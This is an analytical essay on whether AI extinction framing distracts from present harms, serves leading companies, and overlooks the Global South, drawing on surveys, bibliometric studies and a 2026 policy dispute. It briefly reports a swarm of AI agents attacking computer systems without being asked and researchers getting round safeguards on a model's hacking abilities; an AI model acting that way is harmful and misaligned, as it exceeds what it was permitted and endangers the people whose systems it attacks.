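These large experiments, whose hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi published in advance, give good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or job losses. But participants could give every danger a high score, whereas a finance minister cannot spend the same million pounds on two problems. The experiments also did not test the effect of years of such headlines. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that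 discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### Laws, grants and searches

There is less evidence about governments and funders. In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights that year.

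The British government's AI Safety Summit in November gave the critics more support. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers had explained beforehand that national governments and existing international processes were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. This division of work is reasonable, provided those governments and processes do address those problems. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a similar concern from the House of Lords, which warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

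Two prominent organisations that work on present harms did not lose funding in 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright were higher after the burst of news coverage about extinction in spring 2023 than in the months before it, although searches for autonomous weapons fell.

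This evidence makes it unlikely that extinction talk caused a sudden collapse of interest in present harms, but a smaller effect is still possible. The success of ChatGPT made every subject connected with AI more popular, and present harms might have received even more money and attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so a change in their priorities might not have shown up by the end of 2023.

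The public does not seem to pay much attention to extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found extinction the weakest theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit, so the subject is unlikely to have displaced the public's other worries. But Trippenbach and colleagues add that when voters pay little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens to it. If extinction talk does displace other concerns, it is most likely to do so in ministries, legislatures and foundations, where nobody has yet made a thorough before-and-after comparison of budgets or working time.

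Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 essay questioning whether extinction was an urgent priority, said in response to Hoes and Gilardi's results that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* reproduces his comment. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, partly from watching politics. He said that since Biden's executive order, the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

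### How "safety" leaves people out

Silva and Oduro examine what the word "safety" covers in company rules and published research. They are concerned that present harms could receive plenty of attention and still have little effect on what developers must do.

Many leading developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the AI capabilities that would oblige the company to add safeguards or stop. Silva and Oduro observe that these frameworks mostly cover the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, so a typical framework would not require a developer to act if tests showed that its model systematically disadvantaged Black people applying for housing or jobs.

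NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions, and they show that a company can include discrimination if it wants to. NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee for mandatory review. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

The omission matters more now that California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to have such frameworks. Other laws already prohibit discrimination, which partly justifies leaving it out of a safety framework. But those laws mostly apply to the employer or landlord who uses an AI system, and usually only after someone has been harmed, while a safety threshold can stop the developer before release.

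Silva and Oduro explain the omission with the work of the Jamaican writer and theorist Sylvia Wynter. Wynter argues that the modern West treats the white, bourgeois man as if he represented all human beings. She calls this figure "Man" and says that he is "overrepresented". Other people, especially Black and Indigenous people, then appear less than fully human, a view that Europeans used to justify slavery and colonialism. Silva and Oduro think that AI safety repeats this pattern. When researchers decide which harms threaten "humanity", they also decide whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. Wynter argues that anti-Blackness has shaped land, labour and knowledge across the world for centuries, and Silva and Oduro conclude that, on her account, it is catastrophic.

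To test this idea, they gathered 69,290 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and general machine learning. A second stage removed papers for which ethics or safety was only a side issue and recorded details about the remaining 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

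| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Share of all papers in 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Uses automated metrics as evidence | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Uses evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Uses audits as evidence | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety research grew from 0.5% of all papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, mostly alongside ethics research rather than in place of it. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled over the same period, and their share of the total stayed between 5% and 7%. At the machine-learning and language conferences, however, ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025.

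Much of the contrast between 11% and 78% follows from the definitions, so it is less informative than it looks. Silva and Oduro define ethics research as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, so most ethics abstracts should be expected to mention such harms. They define safety research around misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Each paper can belong to only one class, and a paper on social bias in language models normally goes to ethics. A mention of catastrophic risk alone does not count as a mention of harm to people, so an abstract about stopping AI from killing everyone could be among the 89% of safety papers recorded as mentioning no harm to people.

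The choice of definition makes a large difference. Roytburg and Miller had earlier sorted papers from many of the same conferences using a broader definition of safety, which included the general robustness of AI models. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 of the papers labelled as safety in that study and found that only 27% met their own, narrower definition. They acknowledge this and defend their definition because developers use it in their frameworks. That is a good reason to use it in a study of what official "safety" leaves out, but the resulting numbers do not cover everything researchers do to make AI safe.

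Silva and Oduro also report some results that depend less on how they sorted the papers. They found 254 papers with a substantial focus on race, but only three of the abstracts described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of these papers were about harm caused by safety measures, such as toxic-language filters that can work badly for speakers of African American English, but researchers still presented the problem as one of ethics. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts named Black or African-diaspora communities, though some of the papers may discuss them in the main text, which the language model did not read.

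Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm is treated as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed. Their data fit this explanation, but most safety abstracts are about models and hardly mention people of any kind, so the absence of Black communities may be part of a general absence of people. Checking whether safety papers name other groups more often would be a stronger test. Catastrophe is also nearly missing from the research. Only 28 of the safety papers are mainly about AI control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risks. The rest are largely technical studies of how models work, how to attack them and how to train them to behave. This work may help prevent a catastrophe but could also serve other purposes.

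### How separate the two fields are

The division also affects who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers on safety and ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They built a network of co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-author links, compared with the 21.5% expected if the "safety" and "ethics" labels had been assigned at random.

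Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two. This part of their case is weaker, because the figure is still 52.9% when field labels are assigned at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few very prolific people, as it might in any field. Half of the researchers in the network had also published work using terms from both fields.

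The study is good evidence of a social divide between the two fields, but not that one takes resources from the other, since both can grow while ignoring each other. The divide could still do harm in the way that concerns Silva and Oduro, if governments and companies seeking advice on "safety" consult only one group.

### Whether the concerns compete

Many people who worry about extinction reply that work on one AI concern helps with the others. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The forum post *We are fighting a shared battle* makes a political case for cooperation, arguing that the same few companies are the source of both kinds of danger. Bristow and colleagues find that the two camps already support many of the same policies and both believe that technology companies do not take responsibility seriously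 enough.

Roytburg and Miller suggest that auditors could look for the causes of discrimination using interpretability methods, which safety researchers have developed to study what happens inside a model. They also think that safety researchers who want AI to follow "human values" could learn from ethics researchers, who have experience of asking affected communities what they want.

The reply is convincing for measures like these, but not for every measure. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concedes that anyone with a fixed budget has to choose, and that some short-term fixes would fail with more powerful AI. Restrictions on open models, for example, may reduce the risk of catastrophe but also make it harder for outsiders to check models for bias. Whether the two concerns compete therefore depends on the policy.

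Cooperation may also be less equal than it sounds. Trippenbach and colleagues want to reduce catastrophic risk, and they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children to create public demand for regulation. Present harms would get more publicity, but campaigners would choose them for their effect on voters and might never choose a harm that falls on a small or unpopular minority.

### Existential risk that accumulates

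The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further and questions whether present harms and existential risk are separate subjects. Hoes and Gilardi cite Kasirzadeh's paper *Two types of AI existential risk* for the point that the two need not exclude each other. A "decisive" existential risk is the familiar kind, a single overwhelming event such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. An "accumulative" one builds up from smaller harms that interact and gradually weaken a society's institutions, until a shock the society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

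Suppose that AI-generated disinformation leaves people unable to agree on basic facts, that automation puts many of them out of work, and that governments use automated surveillance to control the unrest. None of these would end civilisation alone, but together they might leave countries too divided and mistrustful to cooperate in a pandemic or step back from a nuclear crisis. AlgorithmWatch's example of human rights abuses that weaken democracies describes the same kind of process.

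If Kasirzadeh is right, a person who cares only about existential risk still has a reason to work on some present harms, and a safety framework that ignores those harms is incomplete even by its own standards. But it is hard to tell which harms these are, because almost any harm could lead to an existential catastrophe through a long enough chain of causes. Societies have survived a great deal of disinformation and unemployment, and nobody knows how much more would cause a permanent collapse.

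On the accumulative account, too, preventing present harms matters because it helps civilisation survive. But a hiring system that rejects qualified Black applicants wrongs those applicants even if civilisation is safe. Someone who objects to discrimination for that reason would gain funding and allies from Kasirzadeh's argument, but would still reject the survival-first standard's explanation of why the harm matters.

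## The charge that the framing serves leading AI companies and powerful states

Warnings about extinction may benefit some people more than others, even if they don't distract from present harms. Many of the best-known warnings come from executives whose companies would be subject to any new rules, and critics on the left and the right suspect these executives have something to gain.

The charge combines a claim about motive with a claim about effect. The first is that company leaders warn of extinction in order to sell products, deflect blame or shut out rivals. The second is that rules designed to put survival first favour the companies and states that already lead in AI, whatever anyone intended. Proof that an executive sincerely fears extinction would refute the first claim for that executive, but not the second.

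### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 9 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to.

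Amodei wanted every leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the essay within nine hours.

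David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, replied that night that the companies could slow down without waiting for the government, and that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The next day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility, as Saunders (2026) recounts in *AIPolitics 29*.

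On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On 30 November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for the most capable AI models. It would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and the government could block a release or a training run. Sacks again called this regulatory capture. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summed up the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

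### What critics think the executives want

Critics disagree about the motive. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that the warnings are advertising, since a machine able to destroy humanity must also be worth an enormous investment. Stoller's *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) notes that Anthropic was about to go public, that the leading companies were probably losing money, and that they faced cheaper open-source models from China. From the right, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that more regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

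*The AI distraction machine* (Mulgan, 2026), written three weeks before the September calls, starts from a contradiction facing AI's leaders. To raise capital, they have to say that the technology will transform the world, but if it will, private companies hardly seem the right ones to guide it. Mulgan thinks they escape this contradiction partly by issuing vague statements about existential risk every few years, which distract journalists and politicians from subjects such as facial recognition and copyright. He also accuses many of them of calling for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private.

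Mulgan says the warnings keep regulation away, while Sacks says they are meant to bring it about. These claims can't both be true of the same company at the same time, but each could be true of different companies, which is a reason to look at what each company has lobbied for. Lennard avoids the problem by arguing only that talk of extinction is convenient for the executives, without guessing what they believe.

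### Alexander's reply

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls the stories about corporate motives "clearly false". He points out that many academic AI researchers, who have no company to promote, also report in surveys that they fear existential risk from AI. Yoshua Bengio turned to activism without having worked for a major AI company. Others left such companies and risked or gave up money in doing so. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions.

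Alexander also shows that some of the executives held these views long before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped to make them cooperate, which is recognisably the same idea as his 2026 proposal.

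This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger to help Anthropic. Money could still influence when he speaks or which remedies he prefers, since a person can sincerely hold a belief for years and still use it for profit. Alexander's witnesses are also less independent than they look. Several came from the same small community as the founders of the AI companies, so they may share that community's mistakes even if they don't profit from the companies.

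Some evidence also counts against the advertising theory. AI shares fell in the days after the September warnings, as Lennard acknowledges, and Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit 2026) quotes Coxon, who said that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives express more fear in private than to the press, which, if true, means they are toning down their public warnings.

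Sacks's dare also tested the companies, and they partly passed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks and promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost laughably small.

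The gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law has an innocent explanation, though it looks suspicious. A company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that don't, so a sincere company would want a law that binds everyone, as would a company that wanted to hold its rivals back.

### How safety rules can favour incumbents

The economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is especially prone to this because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that regulatory capture "need not be a corrupt" process, and an honest official who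 has to write rules for an unfamiliar technology will naturally ask its makers for help.

Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026 Sacks used a podcast he co-hosts to accuse Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. In a later reply to the investor Gavin Baker, who had spoken on the same podcast, Amodei wrote that equating regulation with capture gives "an overly simplified picture of the world", and that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power. Each description fits some regulations, so it helps to look at particular rules.

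Sacks's main objection is that audits and evaluators cost about the same whatever the size of the company. If these cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a startup with revenue of $40 million would spend half.

The usual solution is to exempt small developers, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for rules that spare them. But in October, Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A fixed limit covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $40 million now would cost $10 million in four years and still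 be over the limit. Sacks is right about this, although lawmakers could fix it by raising the limit regularly or exempting companies with low revenue.

Exemptions also carry risks. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter.

Parekh describes the power to block training runs as "something close to a license to train". A newcomer would have to raise money and buy computing time without knowing whether the agency would let it finish, while an incumbent could keep selling its existing models. But the leading companies would reach the agency's capability limits first. If the 60-to-90-day wait applied only to models that advance the frontier, it would also delay the front-runner more than companies further behind. Licensing could therefore make the market harder to enter while narrowing the gap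 among the companies already in it.

**Limits on open models.** A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't withdraw the model or see who is using it. A rule requiring developers to monitor use, or to be able to shut a model down everywhere, would therefore effectively ban publishing weights. Businesses that run a free model on their own computers might then have to buy access from a company such as OpenAI. This is the clearest case of a safety rule that would remove a competitor, but the safety argument for it is also fairly strong, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it.

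Competition law normally forbids companies from agreeing to restrict output, and a joint slowdown might count as such an agreement. Amodei says in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses the companies of wanting competition law suspended so that they can form a cartel. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant that as reassurance, but a rival trying to catch up might read it as a plan to preserve the current ranking. A pace set by public officials would be less open to this objection than one the companies negotiated among themselves.

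Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that almost nobody questioned why Coxon's opinion on humanity's survival deserved so much attention. People assumed that those who make the technology must know best, and Ball thinks the industry has encouraged this assumption for years. People who train models know things about them that outsiders don't, but that knowledge is much less help in judging how governments would respond to a crisis or how much risk the public should accept.

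Experts can exert influence before anyone drafts a rule. *Brainrot* (2026) relates regulatory capture to the choice of which AI problems to deal with first, which industry, universities and campaign groups all try to influence. Oldenburg and Papyshev likewise argue that shared pictures of AI's dangers affect what governments fund and which institutions they build. VandeHei and Allen report in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (2026) that by October 2026 the leading companies were going further and creating a national structure to govern themselves.

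Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency instead. Having its own specialists would make the agency less dependent on what companies told it, but the paper on private governance warns that other groups could try to capture such an agency, including doctors, lawyers and teachers whose work AI threatens. Ramzanali and Lenhart also observe that the United States never properly regulated the markets on which AI depends, such as cloud computing and search, and that a few companies came to dominate them. A lack of rules can also favour incumbents, so testing the claim about effect requires comparing each proposal with what would happen without it.

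### Securitisation and the American lead

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe how fear can loosen ordinary political limits, a process political scientists call securitisation. A speaker declares that something people value faces an existential threat. If the audience agrees, it may accept measures it would normally reject, such as secrecy, emergency powers or the suspension of ordinary law. According to the theory, belief in the threat changes what people will allow, whether or not the threat is real.

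Human extinction is so large a threat that it could be used to justify almost anything. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, fears that it will lead to rushed regulation and argues that existing laws, with some changes, are enough. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who pointed out that officials can already charge companies for releasing dangerous products. This is a reasonable answer for most harms, but prosecution after the fact would not help with extinction.

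Amodei's proposals include some protection against emergency rule. Parekh reports that Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking training runs, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Politicians had also accepted few exceptional measures by December. The September warnings had led to a voluntary accord but no new law.

The more serious worry is that a warning about humanity's survival turns into an argument for one country's power. Amodei argues in his September essay that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. In his November essay, he says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he supports cooperating with China on safety while continuing to control exports to it. Johnson, who opposed a moratorium, also warned about China. So Americans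 who disagreed about whether to slow down still agreed that the United States should stay ahead, a view that people in China have no obvious reason to share.

Concern about extinction can also lead to calls for a pause. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would last. He therefore wants to pause development immediately, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. But he would resume development if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, so even his plan keeps the American lead as a fallback.

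### What developers lobbied for

The leading companies mostly did not support strict laws when legislators proposed them, which is evidence against the claim that they wanted regulation to shut out rivals.

| Measure | What developers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, then gave cautious support. | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
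| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked the state to accept federal or European commitments instead. | Newsom signed it |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | A political fund backed by OpenAI's president targeted the bill's sponsor. | Governor Hochul signed it after changes that brought it closer to SB 53 |
| Federal pre-emption of state AI laws (2025) | OpenAI asked for it. Amodei opposed a ban on state rules with no federal law in their place. | The Senate removed a ten-year ban by 99 votes to 1 |

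SB 1047 was the strictest of the state bills. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic wanted the state to have less power to act before a disaster. After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic told Newsom that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although a bill that covered small ones would have been easier to attack as regulatory capture.

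SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic had already published a framework, so the law required little new from it and put pressure on competitors that did less. This gives Anthropic a commercial advantage, but it does little to keep out startups, because the law's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

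OpenAI's record fits Mulgan's account better than Sacks's. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In its essay of November 2026, OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence but, as Parekh points out, named no role for government and no means of enforcement. A company trying to shut out competitors through licensing would have kept asking for licences, though the change of position doesn't prove that Altman was insincere.

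Anthropic is the hardest case to judge. It supported several of these measures when other developers opposed them, so it may have been seeking a competitive advantage. Yet some of its proposals would subject it to more control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should mainly set a minimum, which states could usually exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to bend regulation in its own favor would usually want one weak national law and immunity for anyone who followed it. However, large companies can handle rules that differ by state more easily than small ones can.

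The paper on private governance observes more broadly that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. This suggests that the biggest danger of capture in AI may come from companies weakening rules rather than seeking strict ones. The companies have the means to weaken them. Mulgan puts the industry's federal lobbying budget at more than $40 million for the first half of 2026 and counts about 3,500 lobbyists working on AI in Washington.

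The lobbying record is better evidence of companies' motives than of the laws' effects. A company may oppose a law that later protects it, and the state laws are too new for anyone to tell whether they have made AI markets more concentrated.

### When the warning is sincere and the danger is real

An audit costs a startup the same whether or not the people calling for it sincerely fear AI. Sincere fear may even make the head of a leading company more attached to staying in front. Amodei hopes that competitors will copy Anthropic's safety practices in a "Race to the Top", and he admits that this works better if Anthropic is the leading company. He can therefore believe that AI might kill everyone and, for that reason, that his own company should stay ahead. Even if he is sincere, critics can object that nobody elected him to that position.

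A danger can be real even if someone benefits from the rules against it. Large drug companies can afford clinical trials more easily than small ones can, but untested drugs still poison people. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* accepts that AI could cause many kinds of catastrophe and asks why private companies should have so much power over the human future. This objection supports stricter rules than the companies have proposed. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, which would leave Anthropic and OpenAI with much less to sell.

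## Objections from the Global South about exposure, access and voice

The American dispute about incumbents is mostly about which companies would gain from regulation, but most countries have no leading AI company, and their governments worry more about falling further behind the United States and China. Critics who write from or about the Global South object that existential-risk framing overlooks how much worse an ordinary AI failure could be in a poor country. They also argue that its recommended controls could keep latecomers behind, and that a few rich countries have had most of the influence over which dangers it covers.

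### One failure, two countries

Singh and Vale wrote *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* for the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the social effects of AI. They complain that researchers usually picture existential risks as "one-hit knock-outs", such as asteroids. In their view, a society's vulnerability and exposure help determine which threats are existential for it.

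The idea comes from disaster studies. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, express it as a formula:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in a society's politics, economy, laws or infrastructure that makes the society more likely to succumb to a hazard. Exposure is the contact between hazard and vulnerability. An earthquake, for example, is a risk to a town only if the town lies in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions could give way. PreventionWeb (2015) defines exposure more concretely, as the people, homes and other assets in hazard-prone areas, which makes exposure easier to measure.

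Suppose two countries of 50 million people use the same AI system to run their electricity grids, and a faulty update could shut the system down for ten days. The richer country has connected more of its people to the system, but its hospitals have generators and its engineers can run the grid by hand. In the poorer country, hospitals and water pumps stop, and the government has to wait for a foreign supplier. The figures below are invented.

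| | Richer country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the failure in any year (hazard) | 1% | 1% |
| People who depend on the system (exposure) | 40 million | 10 million |
| Deaths per million of them (vulnerability) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Deaths if the failure happens | 400 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 4 | 100 |

The poorer country has a quarter of the exposure but 25 times the expected deaths. Halving the chance of failure through better testing would save 50 lives a year there. Cutting the country's death rate from AI failures by nine-tenths with generators and trained engineers would save 90, even though the AI would be no safer. Liu and colleagues worry that researchers on existential risk concentrate on hazards and so tend to miss remedies like the generators.

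Weak oversight adds to vulnerability. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that governments differ widely in their ability to audit AI, and that failures in poorly regulated countries can spread abroad. In *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, Magaard (2026) counted fewer than twenty published external audits of AI systems in use in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific over a decade. Governments there use hundreds of algorithms, and some models score populations absent from their training data.

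Even so, a country of 50 million could recover from 10,000 deaths, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who calls an infrastructure failure existential must explain how the damage would become permanent. Liu and colleagues also concede that vulnerability hardly matters for the most extreme hazards. If a superintelligence could kill everyone on Earth, generators would not protect either country. The objection is therefore strongest for disasters that some societies could survive better than others, and for the gradual, accumulative collapse that Kasirzadeh describes.

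Singh and Vale's own examples are military, economic and environmental. They write that Northern armies use partly autonomous weapons mainly against people in the South. A UN panel reported that such weapons had attacked retreating forces in Libya. Chatbots could replace call-centre workers in the Philippines, where the state may be unable to support them. Mining for AI hardware and dumping electronic waste do the most damage in countries with weak environmental protection. Singh and Vale consider these risks "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those in the usual accounts of AI catastrophe.

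They do not show that the magnitudes are equivalent. Some of their evidence on casualties comes from a 2012 report on drones, which human pilots controlled remotely, and losing a call-centre industry would not permanently destroy a country. Their better argument uses Bostrom's own category of a technologically mature future that is flawed beyond repair. They say this category would include a world that escaped a rogue AI but left vulnerable populations in ecological ruin and misery. Bostrom's definition still requires the misery to be irreversible, but it gives no reason to exclude such a future because the people in it are poor.

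The 272 experts in the study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged suppliers of computing power, cloud services and data to be the group least vulnerable to AI risks. The exceptions included cyberattacks, weapons and dangerous capabilities, which are also prominent in most companies' safety frameworks. A critic could suspect that dangers get priority when they also threaten powerful people. But these dangers are also among those that could kill the most people, which would justify prioritizing them whoever was in charge.

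### Access to chips and models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that researchers had reportedly found a way round the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not block only foreign persons at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos.

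The department lifted the controls at the end of June but can reimpose them, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". The power is also a serious problem for poorer countries that rely on American models. The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) argues that the region needs locally relevant, continuously available and politically accessible AI more than it needs the smartest model. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, likewise finds that African developers choose models based on affordability, access and agency.

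In November the United States also began to require licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers would divert them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. An American company could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need.

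The June order concerned hacking, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives national security as the reason for the chip rule, so neither measure was about extinction. But a government trying to prevent an AI catastrophe by controlling who can train or run powerful models would probably use the same tools, and they would probably affect the same countries.

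How much latecomers lose depends on the kind of limit. A worldwide ceiling on the size of training runs could narrow the gap between latecomers and leaders by holding back the leaders, but a rule that let only trusted countries exceed the ceiling would widen the gap. A freeze on new chips would preserve today's extremely unequal distribution of computing power. High-income countries have 86% of the world's top high-performance computing systems, according to The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*, while low-income countries have less than 0.1% of data-centre capacity.

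Safety rules did not cause that inequality, and removing them would not end it. In Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models*, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, complains that many people cannot afford a ChatGPT subscription of about $20 a month. In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, Grigorian (2026) argues that heavily indebted governments have little money for costly AI industrial policies but can still help businesses use the technology. If Grigorian is right, a limit on training the most advanced models would do little harm to most poor countries at first. Losing access to the models they already use could harm them a great deal.

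### The nuclear comparison

On the day the June controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. For countries without such models, the comparison brings to mind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a bomb before 1967, and forbids its other members from acquiring one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes this as a bargain in which the weapon states promised in return to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accept international inspections.

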